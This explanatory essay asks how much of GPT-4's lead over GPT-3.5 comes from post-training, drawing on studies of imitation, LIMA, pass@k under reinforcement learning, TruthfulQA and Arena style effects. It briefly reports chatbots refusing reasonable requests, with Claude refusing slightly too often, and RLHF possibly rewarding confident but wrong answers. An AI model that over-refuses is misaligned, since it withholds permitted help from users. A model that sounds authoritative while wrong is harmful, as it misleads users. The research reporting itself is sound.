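| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers closed seven of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. But 6,000 answers can't have contained most of the facts in the test. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give short answers, which score higher, and from recalling facts that LLaMA already had. Similarly, some of the losses from broad imitation may have come from the chatty style of its training data.

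Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the crowdworkers' ratings, and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. But larger base models raised both benchmark scores and the ratings GPT-4 gave as a judge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more ChatGPT answers.

Crowd workers were impressed because the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the model with the most imitation data.

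In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong, but a reader has to know the subject to notice. The researchers also left out coding prompts, because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the raters never saw the imitation models' answers in one of their weakest areas.

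The experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that RLHF might have done more.

### The claim that tuning teaches style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed a general version of this idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and tuning teaches the model which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for tuning.

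"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from online communities: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied questions but answers in a consistent, helpful style, so they discarded Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

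Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts.

| Opponent | How often LIMA's answer was as good or better |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

The last row matters most here, because text-davinci-003 was a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also beat the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data greatly improved its handling of longer exchanges. OpenAI had needed about as many examples to stop ChatGPT from claiming to send emails.

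The GPT-4 result is less impressive than it looks. The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer outright on the other 57% of prompts. The researchers also wrote most of the test prompts, and those who did had been in contact with the people who wrote training prompts. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues measured which answers people liked, on prompts such as requests for advice and recipes. The imitation experiments showed that such ratings can rise without any gain in knowledge. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant, but it gives little reason to think that post-training can't add anything else.

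### Prompting instead of training

If tuning only teaches style, a good prompt should have much the same effect. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first examined what tuning changes, token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question. Then, for each token in the answer, they gave the underlying base model the question and the preceding tokens, and checked how highly it ranked that token.

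Across 1,000 questions, the token the tuned model chose was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time, and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", which set the tone or structure of an answer or begin a refusal. In an answer about small dogs, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

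These percentages make the two models look more alike than they would be in use. The base model was given the tuned model's text at every step, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. In a 200-token answer, it would still have chosen a different token at about 45 positions, and one different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

Lin and colleagues then gave base models a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with a description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges in the style of ChatGPT. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth, engagement and safety.

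| Model | Base model with the prompt | Tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 4.75 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 4.79 |

For the two stronger base models, prompting scored higher than the developer's own tuning. But in the bottom two rows, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by only 0.04 points, so the test barely detects the quality gap and is poorly suited to explaining it. The open models were also weak at maths and coding, where the right style doesn't help much.

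Size and tuning also have different effects on how well a model predicts ordinary text. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured perplexity, where lower is better, on about 80 million words from books, code, research papers and the web. Llama-2 scored 9.9 with 7 billion parameters and 8.8 with 13 billion. Meta's chat-tuned version of the smaller model scored 13.9. The larger models were better at predicting rare material such as archaic spelling, and the tuned ones were better at predicting dialogue.

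### What more examples add

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis also predicts that extra examples will soon stop helping. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

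$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 10, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26, taking a model from 40% to 50%. This pattern can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it held throughout the range they tried.

Errors of format mostly disappeared within 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the researchers added more.

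They also compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the maths version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24% of the time. So the kind of comparison that Zhou and colleagues used to support their hypothesis can favour a model that gets far more answers wrong.

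Raghavendra and colleagues also tried to teach Llama-3 new facts. They collected 100 news events that happened after its training data ended and wrote two questions about each: a direct one, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a matching two-step one, such as who that artist's father was. Fine-tuning on the events and direct questions raised the base model's score on the two-step questions from 12% to 37%. A version that had already learned multi-step reasoning, from data without any of this news, improved from 27% to 55%.

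This is fairly clear evidence that post-training can add knowledge, since the models had to use the new facts in questions they hadn't trained on. But it doesn't show that post-training is a practical way to teach a model most of what it knows. The experiment covered 100 facts, whereas GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 spanned 57 academic subjects and many languages.

### Eliciting an ability or creating one

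The rise in maths scores is harder to interpret than the news experiment. Llama-3 may have learned to solve new kinds of problem, or it may have become more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. The second is elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. A single attempt at each question can't show which happened.

One way to check whether post-training added an ability is to give the base model a better prompt. If it matches the tuned model after seeing a few worked examples, it already had the ability. If it still falls short, the result is less informative, because a different prompt might have worked. Testing on information the base model could not have seen, as with the news events, avoids that problem but only works for facts.

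For problem-solving, researchers often give each model many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The share of problems solved within $k$ attempts is the model's pass@$k$. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

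| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better when each question is asked once, but with 256 attempts the base model solves both problems and the trained model solves only one. Training therefore made the model more reliable without extending what it could do.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Researchers have mostly applied this test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer form of post-training in which a program checks each answer. The program might compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code through automatic tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's open model R1.

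In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and the program gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. The model therefore moves strongly towards the one that worked.

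*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths, coding and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on competition-style maths problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
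| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the share of problems that the model solved on one attempt, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, a similar trained model solved 19 within the allowed attempts, and the base model solved all of those plus four more. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed four that the starting model had solved.

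Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, and often narrows the range of problems they can solve. They tested six training algorithms and found only small differences between them. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer could beat its base model.

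### Were the extra solutions lucky guesses?

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that base models score highly because some of their correct answers come from faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used another language model to check the reasoning and confirmed by hand that its checks were reliable. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model even at 1,024 attempts per problem.

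They also proved a result about why rewarding correct answers should encourage correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning gives it 30% of the time. If a fifth of the model's attempts reason correctly, the average reward is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

Correct reasoning then scores 0.48 above average and flawed reasoning 0.12 below, so training favours correct reasoning even though the program never checks it. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but it only shows that correct reasoning becomes more common. If the base model never reasoned correctly about a problem, training would have no correct reasoning to reinforce. The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that post-training elicits abilities the base model already has.

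Lucky guesses probably can't explain all of Yue's results either. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model reached the right answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its problems, and the trained model did so on 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by chance. They checked only six AIME problems for each model, and found valid reasoning on five for the base model and four for the trained one.

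Other results are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite one group that found gains with up to 1,024 attempts, particularly on recent programming problems, and another that saw new patterns of reasoning after training but lower pass@$k$ scores. This kind of training seems to mostly improve reliability in the small and medium-sized models researchers have tested, though it may sometimes add new abilities.

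### Problems the model never solves

The advantage formula may explain why new abilities are rare. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, all eight answers in a group of eight will be wrong about 92% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model hasn't encountered a domain or style of reasoning before.

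Training on worked solutions from a stronger model can add abilities the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@$k$ was well above the base model's for every number of attempts. This worked much better than the failed attempts to copy ChatGPT, probably because DeepSeek's data concentrated on reasoning and included the steps, while the ChatGPT data consisted of ordinary conversations on many topics.

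In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit from much less help. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem. They then picked ten problems it seldom solved and ten just beyond its reach, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20, and resumed ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five open models and three maths benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5.

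The solutions to 20 problems can't have covered all the maths in the tests. Cai and colleagues had asked the teacher to check its own work and explore several approaches, so the models may have picked up habits that helped with other problems, though those habits may not have been new to them. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256, so most tests would record it as unable to solve the problem. Pass@$k$ can therefore never quite prove that a base model lacked an ability, though it can show that the model already had it.

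This division of work has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) analyses transformers that learn a simple statistical task. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with a few examples that were hard for the pre-trained model, while reinforcement learning needed a lot of data that wasn't too hard. The paper's version of reinforcement learning leaves out the step where a model tries different answers, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

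### How GPT-4's training differed

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with RLHF and disclosed no large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks for either model. RLHF's reward model can score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, which a program that checks the answer can't do. Many of the newer experiments also drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

If training that directly rewards correct answers mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, RLHF probably didn't give GPT-4 many new ones. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, which fits this.

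Instruction tuning is a more plausible source of new abilities, because people can write solutions that the model would never have produced. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many expert solutions it used for GPT-4. But the GPT-4 base model already beat GPT-3.5 on benchmarks, and instruction tuning can't explain that lead.

A more direct test would give the GPT-3.5 base model several hundred attempts at problems that GPT-4 solves on the first try. If the base model eventually solved most of them with sound reasoning, better post-training might have closed much of the gap. If it solved few, OpenAI would have needed a stronger base model or a large supply of worked solutions to close it. OpenAI's GPT-4 report doesn't include this test.

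## Does the same post-training do more for a stronger base model?

On some tasks it probably does. The best example from OpenAI's models is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 on it before RLHF, and about 12 percentage points ahead afterwards. When post-training and the base model reinforce each other like this, post-training may not account for any single share of the gap. Experiments on other models give some support to the idea that stronger base models gain more from post-training, but the benefit doesn't grow steadily with model size.

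### Why the shares depend on the order

The table gives invented scores out of 100 for all four combinations of base model and post-training recipe, as if OpenAI had built and tested each one.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old base model | 50 | 56 |
| New base model | 62 | 75 |

Post-training's share of the 25-point gap depends on which we change first, the base model or the post-training. If we change the base model first, the score rises from 50 to 62, and the new post-training then raises it to 75, so post-training accounts for 13 points, or 52% of the gap. If we change the post-training first, the score rises from 50 to 56, and the new base model then raises it to 75, so post-training accounts for only 6 points, or 24%.

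The two answers differ by the interaction term:

$$75 - 62 - 56 + 50 = 7$$

These 7 points appear only when OpenAI makes both changes. Averaging the two orders gives post-training 9.5 points and the base model 15.5, but that split is a convention and adds no information about the models.

Narrower questions have definite answers. The new model would have scored 13 points lower if OpenAI had released it with the old post-training. Improving only the post-training would have raised the old model's score by 6 points. Two people can agree on all four scores and still disagree about post-training's share of the gap because they are answering different questions.

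### The two missing cases

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI has published scores for only two of the four cases, each base model with its own post-training. The GPT-4 base model's exam results don't cover either missing case, because that model had no post-training. Schulman remembers the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 as something close to the new base model with the old post-training, but he gives no scores.

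GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in the same month as GPT-4, gives a rough clue about how the old base model performs with newer post-training. In the blind test reported in OpenAI's system card, labelers preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts, but to GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 61.1%. Ignoring ties, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 149 Elo points and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 78, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had closed nearly half of the gap.

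If both versions of GPT-3.5 had the same base model, this would mean better post-training alone was worth almost half of GPT-4's lead in preference ratings. But their base models probably differed, as Turbo seems to have been smaller. A smaller base model would suggest that post-training contributed even more. However, Turbo's pre-training may also have improved, in which case some of the gain came from that instead.

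### What happened on TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief or misconception. A base model can assign a higher probability to a popular falsehood than to the truth. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version in which random guessing gets about a fifth of the questions right.

OpenAI published the results as a bar chart without printing the values. *Scores of GPT3.5 and GPT4 for comparison*, a discussion on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, gives 59% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-3.5. OpenCodePapers' *Question Answering on TruthfulQA* lists the 59% as GPT-4's score after RLHF. The 47% probably belongs to gpt-3.5-turbo, the only post-trained GPT-3.5 in the chart. With 817 questions, a 12-point gap is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

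OpenAI gave no figure for the slight gap between the base models, but we can still make a rough estimate of the interaction. Let $T_0$ be a model's score before RLHF and $T_R$ its score afterwards. Then

$$\underbrace{[T_R(4) - T_0(4)]}_{\text{GPT-4's gain}} - \underbrace{[T_R(3) - T_0(3)]}_{\text{GPT-3.5's gain}} = \underbrace{[T_R(4) - T_R(3)]}_{\text{gap after RLHF}} - \underbrace{[T_0(4) - T_0(3)]}_{\text{gap before RLHF}}$$

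The gap after RLHF was about 12 points. If the gap between the base models was 2 or 3 points, RLHF raised GPT-4's score by 9 or 10 points more than GPT-3.5's.

This compares RLHF with no RLHF, whereas the invented example compares a new recipe with an old one. The difference matters because OpenAI wrote in its launch post that GPT-4's RLHF meant "applying the same process we used with GPT‑3.5". If that is literally true, the finished GPT-4 was the new base model with the old post-training. The base model would then get credit for the whole gap because it was what OpenAI changed, even though very little of the gap was visible before RLHF and someone going by when it appeared would credit RLHF.

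### Knowing the answer and choosing it

*New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's developers, suggests why RLHF might help a stronger model more. A good score requires both background knowledge and what the post calls a truthful orientation, so knowledge helps little if the model still picks the popular falsehood.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that GPT-3.5 has learned the true answer to 60% of the questions and GPT-4 to 80%. Before RLHF, each model chooses the true answer on 40% of the questions where it has learned it, and RLHF raises this to 75%. If we ignore lucky guesses, the scores are as follows.

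| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% | 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% |
| Gap in points | 8 | 15 |

RLHF changes both models in exactly the same way, yet the gap between their scores nearly doubles in points because GPT-4 had more knowledge for RLHF to bring out. But GPT-4's score is a third higher than GPT-3.5's both before and after RLHF, so whether post-training does more for the stronger model can depend on whether we compare point differences or ratios.

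The developers' post gives some support for treating knowledge and truthfulness separately. In the GPT-3 era, larger base models did worse on TruthfulQA because they were better at imitating human errors. Newer base models seem to improve with scale but still score well below chat models that match them on general tests such as MMLU.

A model that sees all of the benchmark's options for a question can also do well by picking the odd one out, because several of the false options may be paraphrases of each other. The developers made a version with only one true and one false option per question. Models performed very similarly on both versions, so the developers concluded that results on the older one are probably valid.

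### Was it really the same process?

OpenAI's documents suggest that GPT-4's post-training differed from GPT-3.5's. According to the system card, OpenAI trained GPT-4's reward models partly on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as not factual, and partly on GPT-4's own corrections of made-up claims. The GPT-3.5 model behind the first public ChatGPT can't have learned from the users' flags, because they hadn't sent them yet.

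According to the system card, work against hallucination raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 30% for "an earlier version" to "around 60%". The card doesn't identify the earlier version. If it was the base model, the rise includes the effects of all post-training. If it was a version of GPT-4 that had already been through ordinary RLHF, the newer data would explain almost all of the improvement, and the launch post's "same process" would be misleading. OpenAI may have meant only that the sequence of steps was the same.

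OpenAI used GPT-4 to improve GPT-4's own training data, which also makes the four-case comparison harder to define. If OpenAI had applied the new recipe to the GPT-3.5 base model, GPT-3.5 might have written its own corrections, which would probably have been worse, or GPT-4 might have written them. If GPT-4 had written them, some of the benefit of its pre-training would have reached GPT-3.5 and shown up as a post-training gain.

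OpenAI did not check its RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions. If the data contained any, a model's score would rise after RLHF while the base model's score stayed the same. The same pattern would appear if RLHF really did more for a stronger base model.

### The same training on different models

A cleaner test is to give models of different strength the same further training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one task, the training examples gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". The researchers then tested whether the model had inferred that the city was Paris by asking which country it was in and what people ate there. In another task, the model was trained on individual coin flips and then had to state how biased the coin was.

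GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Neither model could have known beforehand what City 50337 was, so GPT-4 did better because it learned more from the training. This is good evidence that a stronger model can learn more from the same kind of examples. But OpenAI had already post-trained both models, so the base models may not explain all of the difference. Working out hidden facts also isn't much like learning to be a helpful assistant.

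Earlier experiments varied the size of the base model more directly. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google applied FLAN instruction tuning to models of five sizes and tested them on types of task that the tuning had not included. The tuning improved the results of the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened those of models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

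Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) saw a similar pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed about level when it included some. The larger models' results fit the idea that RLHF mostly makes existing abilities easier to use.

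Post-training can even work when its labels are poor, if the base model is strong enough. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label the answers to language tasks, and then fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{GPT-4 on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{GPT-4 on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

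A value of 0 means that GPT-4 did no better than the model that labelled its data, and a value of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on these tasks. Changing the loss to let GPT-4 keep its confident answers when they disagreed with the labels brought it close to GPT-3.5's level. The method recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF. A strong base model can therefore make up for weak supervision on some tasks, but this experiment gives less reason to expect that in RLHF.

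### A 2026 test with mixed results

Newer evidence makes the answer less clear. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the same set of grade-school maths problems and tested them on GSM8K. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and SimPO is a variant that also needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

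| Parameters | Score before | Instruction tuning | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | +14.4 | +14.4 | +6.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | +23.2 | +17.9 | +7.5 |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | +7.7 | +3.8 | −3.8 |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | +0.6 | +8.0 | +10.0 |

Instruction tuning helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model most and did almost nothing for the largest model, while SimPO helped the largest model most. The 3-billion-parameter row is misleading because that model often gave its answer in the wrong format. More lenient marking raised its score before training from 10.7% to 62.9%.

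The 7-billion-parameter model also had less room to improve. As a share of the remaining errors, DPO's improvement rises from 18% for the smallest model to 26% at 1.5 billion parameters and 33% at 7 billion. SimPO's rises from 8% to 11% to 41%. Instruction tuning's still falls to about 2% for the largest model, and two other preference methods removed a smaller share of errors at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

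Formatting explains some of this too. At 7 billion parameters, Li found that instruction tuning produced some correct answers that the strict marking rejected, while SimPO's answers were unusually well formatted. The largest model was also trained differently, by updating a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, but this made little difference when Li tried both methods on the 3-billion-parameter model.

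Li started from Qwen's instruction-tuned versions, so Alibaba had already post-trained every model. The study therefore measures the effect of a second round of narrow training rather than of turning a base model into an assistant. The largest model may also have had little left to learn from grade-school problems. Still, the results show that a stronger starting model doesn't always gain more from the same data, and that whether it does can depend on the training method.

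## Why do human ratings and benchmark scores disagree?

Human ratings and benchmark scores disagree because people judge more than correctness, and because most of what they ask a chatbot is fairly easy. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. A human rating depends on whether an answer seems correct, but also on whether it is relevant, clear, pleasant in tone and long enough.

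Ratings can therefore rise without any gain in ability, as they did for the small models that imitated ChatGPT's style. Ability can also rise without much effect on ratings. Suppose two models do equally well on 70% of prompts, so votes there split evenly, and the stronger model wins 90% of the votes on the other 30%. Its overall win rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.62$$

which is a lead of about 85 Elo points. Even if it won every vote on the harder prompts, its win rate would be only 65% and its lead about 108 points.

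*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 Arena comparisons and used a language model to score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. About 40% of the answers got full marks. Differences between the models' average scores accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. A single user's vote between two answers is therefore weak evidence about which model is more accurate in general.

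### What raters notice and what they miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors lower an answer's rating. Crowd workers checked answers for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered human ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt also lowered them, but by much less. One reason may be that a refusal is obvious, while checking facts takes work. Crowd workers agreed with each other much more about refusals than about factual errors.

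First impressions also affected crowd workers' judgement. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer under the wrong question. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though changing the question didn't make the answers any less accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers didn't see these instructions. The researchers checked some of the answers carefully themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

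| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of what the researchers found. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so chance may explain why they found more errors in the assertive answers than in the ordinary ones. But crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in both. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

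Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Good answers may simply sound more confident, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. If it did, RLHF would train models to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings, but the models also differed in many other ways.

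In a study of programming questions, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

Raters care about accuracy when they can judge it. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much each feature of an answer affected Arena votes, and accuracy mattered most. Arena visitors write their own questions, so they may know more about the subject than a crowd worker who is assigned a question. However, the accuracy scores came from a language model, which may make mistakes similar to people's.

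Part of the disagreement between ratings and benchmarks reflects real differences in what people want from an answer, such as more detail or fewer tables. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that chooses among ten models' answers to find the one best suited to each user and prompt. Its answers had a predicted win rate of 65% against those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the study. Yet the models it picked averaged 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini.

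### Length and formatting

When Patel asked why chatbots all sound alike, Schulman said it is partly because people like bullet points, structured answers and "the big info dumps". He also pointed to how OpenAI collects ratings. Training usually covers one message at a time instead of a whole conversation, so a short reply that ends with a clarifying question looks less complete than a long one that covers every possibility, even if the short reply would lead to a better conversation.

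How quickly the text appears may matter as well. Schulman suggested that people who have to wait for text want the model to get to the point, but people who receive the whole answer at once may not mind boilerplate because they can skim it. He couldn't say how much of the style came from OpenAI's choices in post-training and how much from people's real preferences.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate style from content in Arena votes. LMSYS added the style of the two answers to the regression that produces the ratings, so that the probability of answer A beating answer B became

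$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability, as in a reward model. Each $z$ is a difference in style between the two answers, measured by their length in tokens or their number of headers, lists or bold passages. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights $\gamma$ together from the votes. A model that wins mainly by writing longer answers then gets a lower $\beta$, because the length term accounts for some of its wins.

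LMSYS measured each style difference between two answers relative to their total, as $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$. A difference of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled these values so that a typical difference counts as 1.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and the three kinds of formatting had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong and one gives an answer that is longer by a typical amount, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of 43 Elo points. A typical difference in the number of lists is equivalent to only about five Elo points.

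Controlling for style changed the rankings of several models:

| Model | Arena rank | Rank with style control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 9 |

The two small models fell and the larger ones rose, so style had helped the small models keep up. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, from the newsletter Interconnects, examined votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It attributed GPT-4o-mini's high rank to its distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. The second reason fits Hosking's finding that refusals lower ratings more than anything else.

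LMSYS's tables of rank changes don't include GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4. The method can also correct too much. A model that works through a problem step by step may write a longer and better answer, and the regression could attribute the effect of the better quality to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

AlpacaEval provides better evidence on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers to 805 instructions against its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how models' win rates changed when they were told to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. It then used a regression similar to LMSYS's to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length.

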